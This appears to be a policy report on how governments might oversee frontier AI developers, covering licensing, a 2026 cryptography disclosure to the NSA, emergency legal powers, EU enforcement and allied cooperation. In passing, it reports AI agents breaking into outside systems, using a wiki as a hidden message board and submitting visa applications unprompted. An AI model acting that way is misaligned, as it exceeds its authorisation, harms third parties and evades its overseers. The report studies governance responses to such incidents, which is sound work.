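| Proof of success | A test explosion | Trials with tens of thousands of volunteers | No settled test for loss of control |

The Manhattan Project cost roughly $35 billion in today's money. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend that much every two and a half weeks in 2026. In 1942 the government was the only possible customer for a bomb, no company had a competing product, and there were no shareholders to buy out. A government that took over frontier AI today would be taking over a business that already serves more than a billion people.

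Another difference, according to Khanna, is that inspectors can guard uranium but not code and know-how, which have already spread across borders. This is true of older models and published methods, but training a frontier model still takes an enormous number of chips in a few large data centres. Because those data centres are easier to find than a stolen file, nuclear-style inspection would carry over to AI better than secrecy would.

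One episode from the Manhattan Project supports Forethought's worry about pausing, because work continued after the race that had justified it was over. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had none. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos, but nearly everyone else kept working.

Warp Speed is a better model for most purposes. The government backed several companies that were using different methods, promised to buy doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and helped manufacturers get scarce supplies, all without having to own the firms. The same approach would suit safety tools, secure data centres or the repair of vital software. It would not settle whether a new model is safe to release, because nobody has an equivalent of the vaccine trials. Government money would also have much less influence on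 AI companies that can raise tens of billions of dollars privately than it had on vaccine makers.

### Getting the powers without the shares

Governments can get most of what supporters want from ownership at lower cost through taxes and regulation. Taxes can raise the money, inspectors with a legal right of entry can collect the information, and a narrow statutory power can stop a dangerous release or training run. A licence for the few largest developers could combine the inspections with the power to stop a release or training run, with the same time limits and appeals that any power to delay a release needs. Licensing would still give a president new ways to punish a company, but a company can challenge a regulator in court more easily than it can resist its owner.

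A golden share is a reasonable second choice if Congress will not pass a licensing law. It should cover a short list of decisions, such as selling the company to a foreign buyer or publishing the weights of a model above a set level of danger. An independent official should hold it and be required to give reasons in writing. The president controls the US Steel share, and giving the president a similar veto over AI models would repeat the problems of the secret review framework with more legal force.

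Temporary public ownership makes sense only when a developer with dangerous models is about to fail and no trustworthy buyer exists. Congress could pass a law for this in advance, as it has for failing banks. The law would require an independent valuation, limit how long the state may keep the company and ban merging it with another frontier developer.

If the administration does accept shares, a few records would show whether the shares were affecting its judgment. Congress could compare how long reviews take for companies that gave stock and companies that did not, and how often CAISI publishes critical findings about each group. It could also check whether the fund's managers ever voted against a company's board, because a fund that always votes with management gives the public no more control than it has over Intel.

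## Preparing for dangerous discoveries and emergencies

The United States had two AI emergencies in 2026. During the summer, AI agents broke into computer systems outside their developers' control. In December the public learned that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. State ownership of AI developers would not have prevented either emergency. In both cases the government needed to learn of the problem early, tell the right people and have some means of responding.

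The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025) that managing AI's risks would support American leadership in the technology. The December case is the best test so far of how prepared the government was.

### The cryptography disclosure

Banks, websites and messaging services rely on encryption based on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. RSA, a common encryption method, depends on the difficulty of finding which two prime numbers were multiplied to make a very large number, and elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a different problem. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve both, so NIST has published "post-quantum" standards that use other mathematics.

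- Summer 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google tell the NSA and CAISI that their models are making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.
- June: President Trump signs Executive Order 14412 to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption.
- 28 July: Anthropic openly publishes two attacks in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other works on a cut-down version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither affects a system in use.
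- October and November: Anthropic and then Google stop AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters story, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).
- 30 November: Anthropic publishes a theoretical attack on some post-quantum methods, which outside cryptographers judge impractical.
- 2 December: The NSA urges operators of the government's most sensitive networks to switch immediately, citing private disclosures by AI companies. Eight technology companies support the call.
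- 3 December: The New York Times reports that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research.
- 5 December: Anthropic and OpenAI confirm in a joint statement that their researchers found the weaknesses.
- 6 December: Reuters reports that the NSA is considering lasting restrictions.
- 8 December: The NSA pushes back on the reports and says it isn't slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

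### What the companies confirmed and what the press added

The joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) posted on its website, is only five paragraphs long. Most of the story about the NSA's role comes from anonymous sources.

| Question | Companies' joint statement | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| What did the models find? | Weaknesses in the mathematics of "some" cryptography, with no immediate threat to the public | The companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough compute |
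| Whom did the companies tell? | The US government, "promptly" | The NSA and CAISI, in talks that began in the summer |
| Did research stop? | No pause announced. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld methods and exact dates | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI paused at the NSA's request |
| What comes next? | More safeguards against models helping to develop attacks | Possible security clearances for researchers, and a "first look" at findings for the NSA |

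Reports that the NSA asked AI developers to pause cryptography research differ in some details. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays that the agency also wanted further work confined to a small team coordinating with it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied. The strongest on-the-record support comes from Sam Altman, who said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided it gets to make such decisions about encryption research, but he did not say that OpenAI had paused. The NSA insists that it is not slowing AI, but that does not settle whether it asked for a pause in one field.

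In a statement prepared in close consultation with the government, the companies also hinted at a disagreement by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

### What was ready and what was improvised

The replacement was ready because NIST had begun the competition for post-quantum standards in 2016 and published the first three in 2024, so officials could tell people what to switch to. The companies were already testing their models' cryptographic ability before release, and they knew officials who could understand the results. According to the public account, these arrangements worked, and defenders heard of the weaknesses before any attacker used them.

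Public communication went much worse. On 2 December the NSA warned of "a significant threat" to cryptographic systems, in a release quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). The same day, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office jointly stated that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true of a danger that is years away, but none of the agencies explained that clearly. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed, that it was "a big deal", and that people should assume RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, told people they were reading too much into the advisories.

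Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, plunged. By Saturday a US official was assuring Caputo, Pantazi and Kay that "People don't need to hoard food" (*The world is not ending*, 2026). VandeHei reported that the NSA had issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected. This may explain some of the confusion.

NIST sets the civilian standards and should have been the obvious source of advice for everyone outside the military. It posted its statement at 5:33 p.m. on 3 December, a day after the NSA's (NIST, 2026). The security researcher Christopher Soghoian complained that the statement named no algorithms, did not seem to address the private discoveries and was not linked from NIST's home page. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) also warned that frightened organisations might take down important systems by rushing the switch.

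### When agents break into real systems

Officials had months to consult before saying anything publicly about the encryption weaknesses, but an AI agent loose on the internet can do damage within hours. The first victim usually has no agreement with the developer or the government.

OpenAI said in a report on 26 August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This admission is useful because it means there were signs that somebody could have acted on. UK AISI reacted faster to its own incident that month, but only after its agents had already acted against outsiders.

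After an Anthropic model submitted visa applications in the autumn, the Super Intelligence Force told companies to report such behaviour, but no federal statute set a deadline for reporting it or a penalty for failing to do so.

Officials could do little more than ask questions after any of these events. The FBI can investigate a break-in, but the main federal computer crime law generally applies only to people who gain access knowingly or intentionally. A prosecutor would struggle to show that a developer intended what its agent did. The government had no specific power to make a company switch off an agent, preserve its logs or warn the victim.

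A company should therefore call the victim before the government, or at the same time. If officials insist on checking a report before anyone passes it on, the agent may still be inside the victim's network while they check it.

### What has to exist before the next one

Companies need one telephone number that someone answers at any hour. At present, a developer that makes a dangerous discovery could reasonably call the NSA, CAISI, CISA, the FBI or the Super Intelligence Force. CAISI is a sensible place for the number because it already has testing agreements with the main developers, though its small staff would need help to cover nights. The duty officer would record the time of the call and pass the report to whichever agency can act. Each company should also name a contact and a deputy who may call without waiting for lawyers or the chief executive.

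Both sides also need people with clearances. A clearance can take months, so the government should sponsor at least two specialists per field at each large developer before there is anything secret to discuss. NIST's cryptographers also need clearances, because they have to decide what happens to the civilian standards. Clearances will not cover everyone, because the companies employ many foreign researchers. One of Reuters' sources said some of them could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Officials should agree beforehand on how someone who makes a discovery but cannot get a clearance will keep working on the problem.

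#### Secrecy with an end date

The companies had good reason to withhold their methods while most of the world still used the weak systems. But secrecy has a drawback, which the mathematician Michele Mosca expressed as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to switch encryption, and *z* the number of years until an attack works. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some data will be exposed, because spies can store encrypted files today and read them once the attack works.

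Suppose a hospital must protect each record for 10 years and needs three years to switch encryption, and an attack becomes practical in eight years. All the records it sends during those three years will be readable before they stop being sensitive. Switching in six months would reduce that to six months of records. A vague warning will probably delay the switch, because the hospital will not know whether its own system is affected.

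Once a replacement exists, officials could quickly name the affected system but keep the method of attacking it secret for a fixed period, such as six months, after which someone would have to justify an extension in writing. Naming a system tells attackers where to look, but they may already be able to work that out from public guidance. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA had already published a list of encryption methods for its operators to remove, including some that websites commonly use. Filippo Valsorda, an independent cryptographer, used the guidance to infer that the weakness might lie in 256-bit elliptic curves, an inference that skilled attackers can also make but most hospitals cannot.

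The NSA should not be the only agency deciding when secrecy ends, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. A "first look" at every significant finding would give it a reason to delay warnings about flaws it could use for spying. The government has an interagency procedure for weighing such conflicts, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but Soghoian argues that the process favours secrecy. Sending each finding to NIST and the NSA at the same time would be a simple safeguard.

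#### Allies

Almost every country uses the same encryption, so a weakness found in California is immediately a problem in London and Tokyo. The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, publicly confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). His confirmation was valuable because he did not work for the companies or the US government. Earlier in the year, allied intelligence agencies had also worked together on a public warning about AI-powered attacks (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*).

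The public does not know which other governments received a briefing in December. A list of whom to brief, agreed in advance, would spare officials from choosing during a crisis. It should include the bodies that run civilian networks as well as spy agencies.

### What the law lets officials compel

The NSA reportedly asked the companies to pause. If one had refused, officials would have had to look for authority in laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

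| Law | What it could require from a developer | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Fill government orders before others, devote services or facilities to national defence, and supply information | Cannot force employees to work, and most powers lapse unless Congress renews them |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Stop dealings in which a foreign country or person has an interest | Needs a declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad |
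| Export controls | Keep a model or technical data from foreign nationals, including employees | Generally do not cover information already published |

The Defense Production Act is most useful for getting help. In an encryption emergency, the president could give a hospital network's order for computing or security services priority over other customers' orders. The act also lets competing companies coordinate under a government-approved agreement, with some protection from antitrust law. This would help if several developers had to share details of the same flaw.

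Lawyers disagree about how far the act reaches beyond a company's normal products. The question came up in February, when Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which limits how its models can be used. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. A company could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, and that a model retrained without safeguards would be a new product. The government could reply that a private policy cannot override a law meant for national defence. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead, so no court had to decide.

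It is even less clear that the act lets a president stop research. The act gives broad authority to "allocate" services and facilities, and a government lawyer could argue that this includes allocating none to a dangerous project. The opposing view is that Congress wrote the act to get things made, and would have said so plainly if it had meant to let presidents shut down a field of science. Critics objected on similar grounds when President Biden used the act to demand regular safety reports, but Trump ended that requirement before the courts could rule on it.

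The emergency economic powers are better suited to theft or foreign access. A president could block a foreign buyer from acquiring a model's weights, or freeze the American assets of a company that had stolen them. It would be much harder to use the powers against an American company's research on its own servers. The law's exemption for "informational materials" helped TikTok defeat restrictions in court in 2020, and lawyers could argue about whether it covers model weights. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the law did not authorise Trump's tariffs, so officials should not expect judges to interpret its powers broadly.

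Export controls are the quickest of the three. In June, they led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. They are a clumsy way to manage a discovery because they restrict people by nationality rather than by whether they can be trusted. When the government used them against encryption software in the 1990s, it faced free-speech lawsuits and eventually dropped most of the restrictions.

None of these laws clearly lets an official order a short, confidential pause in an American company's research. Congress could grant a narrow power to pause a named project for 14 days on written evidence of serious danger, and require a judge's approval for any extension.

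### Whether to slow the research

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes caution about publishing from slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser shared the 2012 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

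Goldwasser argues that because nobody can prove most ciphers are safe, confidence in a cipher grows when capable people try to break it and fail. If those attempts are stopped, she says, a weak cipher stays weak and defenders learn of the weakness later, while researchers in other countries continue. She accepts that discoverers should keep a dangerous result private while others prepare.

In July another cryptographer, Matthew Green, argued that this is the best time for AI to become good at breaking encryption, because the world is already replacing its current methods (quoted in Willison, 2026). Flaws that emerge now can still change which new methods people adopt.

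The case for restriction is that a working attack is dangerous to have, because it can be stolen. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the research. Models may also find attacks in weeks that institutions need years to defend against. A pause might then help defenders, even if a competitor eventually finds the same attacks.

How much a pause helps depends on how close the competitor is. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had cost Anthropic nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese researchers kept working on the same problem, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of that lead. This calculation is crude, because a company that pauses its code-breaking work can still improve its models in every other way. But it shows why an open-ended pause makes little sense.

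Goldwasser has the better argument over any period longer than a few months. A small team could do the work on isolated computers, without releasing the attack or giving ordinary customers access. This would address most of the worry about theft, and the NSA reportedly wanted something close to it. Admitting only researchers with American clearances would be a mistake, because many of the people best able to find and fix the flaws are foreign. A complete stop is justified when a company cannot secure the results, and should last only until it can.

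### An exercise to run before the next discovery

An agency can find most of the gaps described here in a one-day exercise with about 20 people and no special equipment. CAISI could host it, with the NSA, NIST, CISA, the FBI, one developer, a hospital network and a British official taking part. Participants should use the real telephone numbers, clearances and legal texts, because if they assume these exist, they will not discover that any are missing.

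At 9 a.m. the developer's contact reports that an unreleased model has found a way to forge the digital signatures that protect software updates. At 10 the organisers reveal that an agent used the method during a test and installed a program on the hospital network's computers. At noon a journalist who knows part of the story calls. At 2 p.m. the developer refuses to stop its research, and the organisers ask the government's lawyers what the government can do that day.

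| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| First call | A duty officer answers and logs the report within 15 minutes | The company tries three agencies, or calls an official it happens to know |
| Briefing | Cleared specialists from the company, the NSA and NIST are talking within two hours | The people who understand the flaw are not allowed to discuss it |
| Victim | The hospital hears by 10:30 and gets instructions it can follow | Officials are still debating what is classified while the program runs |
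| Public message | One agency says who is affected and what to do, and the others repeat it | Two agencies describe the danger differently |
| Allies | The British official gets the same technical facts the same day | London learns of the flaw from the journalist |
| Authority | Lawyers name a law, the official who can use it and its limits by 5 p.m. | The only plan is to ask again, or to threaten the company's contracts |
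| End of secrecy | Someone records a review date and is responsible for keeping it | Everyone agrees to decide later |

The organisers should change the scenario each time and not tell the duty officer the date in advance. They should also run the exercise once with the developer's usual contact on holiday, to check that someone else at the company is cleared to explain the flaw.

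## What governments outside the United States can do

In June 2026, American export controls led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for customers everywhere, and no foreign government had a say in the decision. Most governments host no leading developer, so the companies' head offices, chips, senior researchers and unreleased models are out of their reach.

Most of these countries have little money to spend on catching up. American AI companies attracted $109.1 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with $4.5 billion in Britain (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). Foreign officials also have little power as customers. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who make policy for British public services or work in them, one of whom described local councils as "sort of at the mercy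 of vendors". A national government can bargain harder than a council, but even the Pentagon's money gave it little influence over Anthropic.

A government outside the United States can regulate what companies sell in its market, fund its own models, pool resources with allies, or negotiate international agreements.

### Legal power over a market

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model to the EU's roughly 450 million consumers, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, inform businesses that build on them, and follow copyright rules. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the bills before Congress. Developers of such models must also test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft,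 and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

The European Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. On 2 August 2026 it gained four powers, which it exercises through its AI Office. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists them by article.

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or have someone else do it, and demand access |
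| 93 | Order a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, a 3% fine would be about $2 billion, or about 2,000 times New York's maximum fine for a first violation. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers to a request for information or for refusing access.

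The Commission normally has to hold a structured discussion with a company before giving an order under Article 93. The company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. This is a practical way to turn pledges into legal duties without writing a new law for each one.

#### How the Commission has used its powers

The European Union needed better information. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of July's Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

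On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies received them, but most were not yet in informal contact with the office, as Cornelißen notes. The Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among the recipients. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

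The incident rules had their first prominent test when OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but would not say when. The company's leaders had reportedly known about this for weeks. The law therefore produced a report that American officials had no statutory right to demand, but outsiders cannot tell whether it arrived in time to be useful.

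By 10 September the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra a week earlier. It is unclear whether the European Commission demanded access or the companies offered it. On 11 September a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalling models, though the Commission had not recalled any.

These are useful results for powers less than six weeks old, but they are not yet evidence that the Commission would cut European businesses off from a popular model in a dispute with an American company and perhaps the American government.

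#### Where market power stops

A recall would remove a model only from Europe, so an agent running in California could still break into an Austrian website. The law also gives regulators much less power over a model that a company uses only for its own research and never offers to Europeans.

A government's market power also depends on the size of its market. An American developer would lose a great deal of money by leaving the European Union, but it might find leaving a country of five million people cheaper than complying with that country's rules. A small country could avoid this problem by accepting compliance with EU rules as sufficient and asking for the same incident reports that the EU receives. Companies would have little extra work, and the country would not need its own team to evaluate every model.

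### Public models and sovereign funds

Switzerland has built its own model, Apertus, through two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Anyone can download the weights and inspect the training data, code and methods. The Swiss AI Initiative's paper *Apertus* describes two main sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on text in more than 1,000 languages.

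The cost was modest by industry standards. In their 2025 technical report, the developers estimated that training the larger version would take about 90 days on 4,096 advanced Nvidia chips once everything was working. That is 8.8 million chip-hours (4,096 × 90 × 24), which would cost about $27 million at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, not counting salaries, data or failed experiments.

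The first large Apertus model is correspondingly far from the frontier. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for every token, or fragment of text. With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the model needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the European systemic-risk threshold and about a sixteenth of the American one.

Apertus's developers say it competes with leading open models of the same size. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that after a year the model had passed four million downloads and found real uses, but weaknesses on important tasks still made it less competitive. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a developer may download a model many times or never run it.

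The canton of Ticino has a version of Apertus adapted for in-house translation, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *APERTVS.ai*. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) reports that the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its AI assistant, Lumo, in September 2026, which gave the researchers their first direct feedback from everyday users. A public model that has gone a year without such feedback will probably fall behind commercial ones on the tasks people care about most.

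Apertus is good value as a research tool and a source of expertise. Switzerland now has people who have trained a large model and can judge a supplier's claims. No foreign government can switch off a copy on a Swiss server. But a bank cannot rely on Apertus to find software flaws as well as Mythos does.

The European Union has larger plans. Its OpenEuroLLM project started in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million and 20 partner organisations, to build open models covering all official EU languages. The same month, the Commission proposed raising €20 billion for several "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. That is only about a tenth of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026. The gigafactories could still supply computing for universities, public services and government testers, but more chips will not by themselves produce a competitive developer. The Commission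 should judge the programme by the work users complete on the machines, not by the number of chips installed.

#### Britain's sovereign fund

Britain has put money into companies instead of a single public model. In 2025 it set aside up to £500 million, about $670 million, for its Sovereign AI Unit. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much in less than four days on average, so the fund is too small to buy much influence over a frontier developer. It has to look for smaller companies that Britain might otherwise lose or that fill a gap in the supply chain.

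Freedom-of-information disclosures in July 2026 showed that over a third of the companies backed by the government's flagship AI fund were American-owned, according to *Who owns the future?* (Darling, 2026). Darling treats this as part of a wider failure to run essential services for the public.

Whether the finding shows a failure depends on what the money was for. An American-owned company can employ British researchers and pay British taxes. But if ministers wanted technology they could count on in a dispute with Washington, American ownership is a serious weakness, because American officials have legal power over the owner. A fund with "sovereign" in its name should at least publish which of these aims each investment serves.

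Even if the government buys from a British start-up, a foreign company can later acquire that start-up. Google bought DeepMind, then Britain's most promising AI company, in 2014. Ministers can now block such sales on national security grounds. The fund could add its own conditions, such as advance notice of any sale and a permanent licence for public services to use the technology. Some founders would object that these terms lower the price a buyer would pay, so it makes sense to reserve them for products that Britain could not easily replace.

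### A joint project with allies

If no single ally can afford a frontier developer, several might share one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes this as one of four linked institutions:

- national rules for the largest training runs;
- an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to harmonise those rules and check that countries enforce them;
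- an agreement that denies the most advanced chips to countries without approved rules;
- a partnership of the United States, allied governments and companies that would train frontier models together.

The partnership would concentrate frontier training in a few highly secure facilities. Belfield argues that it could be more legitimate, safer and less open to misuse than projects run by large technology companies or by one country. Its members would first agree on and run a pilot, then gradually invest more as they learned from the results. Other frontier projects would join later, and finally the partners would seek agreements with adversaries.

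Access to chips is the main reason to take part. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas controlled nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Several of those chip companies are in allied countries. The Dutch firm ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. This gives the Netherlands more bargaining power than its AI industry alone would, but only if it coordinates with Washington, because ASML also relies on American parts.

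#### Cost, speed and American control

Belfield expected the largest training runs of 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. If the project cost $200 billion over five years and the United States paid half, ten allies splitting the rest equally would each pay $2 billion a year, more than 20 times what Britain spends on UK AISI. Companies could pay part of the bill, but they would want products to sell in return, which would bring back some of the commercial pressure the project is meant to remove.

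Belfield acknowledges that building all four institutions could take years or decades. The pilot limits the risk of wasting money, since members can stop if it fails. But by the end of a two-year pilot, the private companies might be several generations of models ahead.

American control is the hardest objection for allies to answer, because Washington would lead the project and could restrict the chips it depends on. They have reason to worry. British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project under an agreement to share information, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off, and full cooperation did not resume until 1958. Before paying for anything large, allies would need copies of the weights on their own soil and voting rights that an American president could not cancel. Washington would be reluctant to grant either, partly for fear that the weights would be stolen.

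The project would concentrate power less than a purely American one. But because agreements with adversaries come last, China's rivals would pool their chips for years before anyone offered China terms.

Shared testing is a more realistic first step. Ten countries paying $9 million each could fund a body about the size of UK AISI, which already works with CAISI on some assessments. The new body would still need the developers' cooperation or a legal right of access, so it would work best with the European Commission as a member. It could also give smaller countries a technical opinion independent of both the seller and the superpowers, which they rarely have.

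### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A day later, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the signatories, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

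The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration is weak. It has no penalties, deadlines or shared limits on risk. Some of its promises would be much easier for a signatory to escape than others.

| Promise | How firm it is |
|---|---|
| Developers will be able to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Firm wording, but nobody has to test the mechanism |
| Developers will support independent evaluation | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with existing arrangements |
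| Signatories will publish evaluation results in a standard format | Only results that are not sensitive |
| Companies and governments will share warnings of serious incidents | They will explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels | A clear commitment, which each government can carry out alone |

The shutdown promise is the most valuable because it covers models that a company never releases. A signatory could make it credible by letting an outside evaluator watch a drill in which staff stop a large group of agents and confirm that none is still running. The evaluation promise adds almost nothing for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have evaluators on site under terms they chose.

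Without waiting for the companies, the governments could agree on one form for incident reports and open their whistleblower channels within months. If they have done neither by the declaration's first anniversary, the Paris Call will have changed very little.

### The United Nations' one-year request

Two weeks after Paris, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that companies must also be held accountable (Xinhua, *UN chief calls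 for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

None of this is binding, because a secretary-general cannot make law. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, 2026), so his successor will inherit the deadline. The Security Council can impose obligations on countries, but the United States and China can each veto them.

Agreeing on a treaty with inspections within a year would be extraordinarily fast. The International Atomic Energy Agency was created in July 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, even though both superpowers supported it and inspectors could count the nuclear material. A year is enough to agree on something more limited, such as a common definition of a serious incident and a list of officials who can receive a report at any hour.

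The UN can also bring in countries that other groups overlook. Participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. Universities in the Caribbean, for example, could use a pool to test how models perform in local languages and public services.

### How China deals with its own developers

China is the only country besides the United States with a large group of developers near the frontier. By mid-2026, independent assessments put its leading models three to eight months behind the best closed American ones, according to Prabhakar and colleagues.

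Since 2023, China has generally required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. This is strong evidence that a government can put many models through a compulsory process without stopping the industry. It is weaker evidence about safety, because much of the testing concerns what a model says about politics. The rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China.

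Small shareholdings can give Chinese officials influence over companies. In 2021 a state-linked investor bought 1% of one of the main Chinese subsidiaries of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and got one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The American government's much larger stake in Intel did not come with a board seat.

In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes a cycle in which Chinese officials leave a new technology industry alone, crack down abruptly when leaders turn against it, and relax when growth suffers. In 2020, for example, regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them. Companies treated this way learn to anticipate what leaders want, which helps the government control them but discourages their managers from reporting bad news.

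### What Washington can borrow

The European power to demand information would suit the United States well. Developers' offices, records and engineers are mostly in America, so an American inspector could check an answer more easily than an inspector from Brussels could. Congress could copy the European fines for misleading replies, and could let a regulator make a company's own commitments binding after a hearing. The Accord's signatories have already written commitments that would suit this procedure.

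Threatening to close the market is less useful for the United States than for other governments. Washington can already put pressure on a company through its staff, chips and buildings, and an American recall would hurt domestic customers first. The United States also doesn't need a sovereign fund to keep companies in national hands, since the leading developers are already American. China's results depend on a party that courts and newspapers cannot challenge. An American president who copied China's use of board seats without considering the restraints that courts and newspapers provide would get the abuses as well as the influence.

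One lesson from Switzerland that applies to the United States is that people learn to judge large models by building one. A government can do this for a small fraction of what it costs to compete at the frontier. American agencies could train a modest open model mainly to build their staff's skills, and count it a success even if few people downloaded it.

The weakness of other governments should also concern Washington, because customers who fear a sudden cut-off have a reason to choose Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. American officials could reduce that fear by promising allied governments advance notice of any order that would disable a model they use, unless the notice itself would create a danger.
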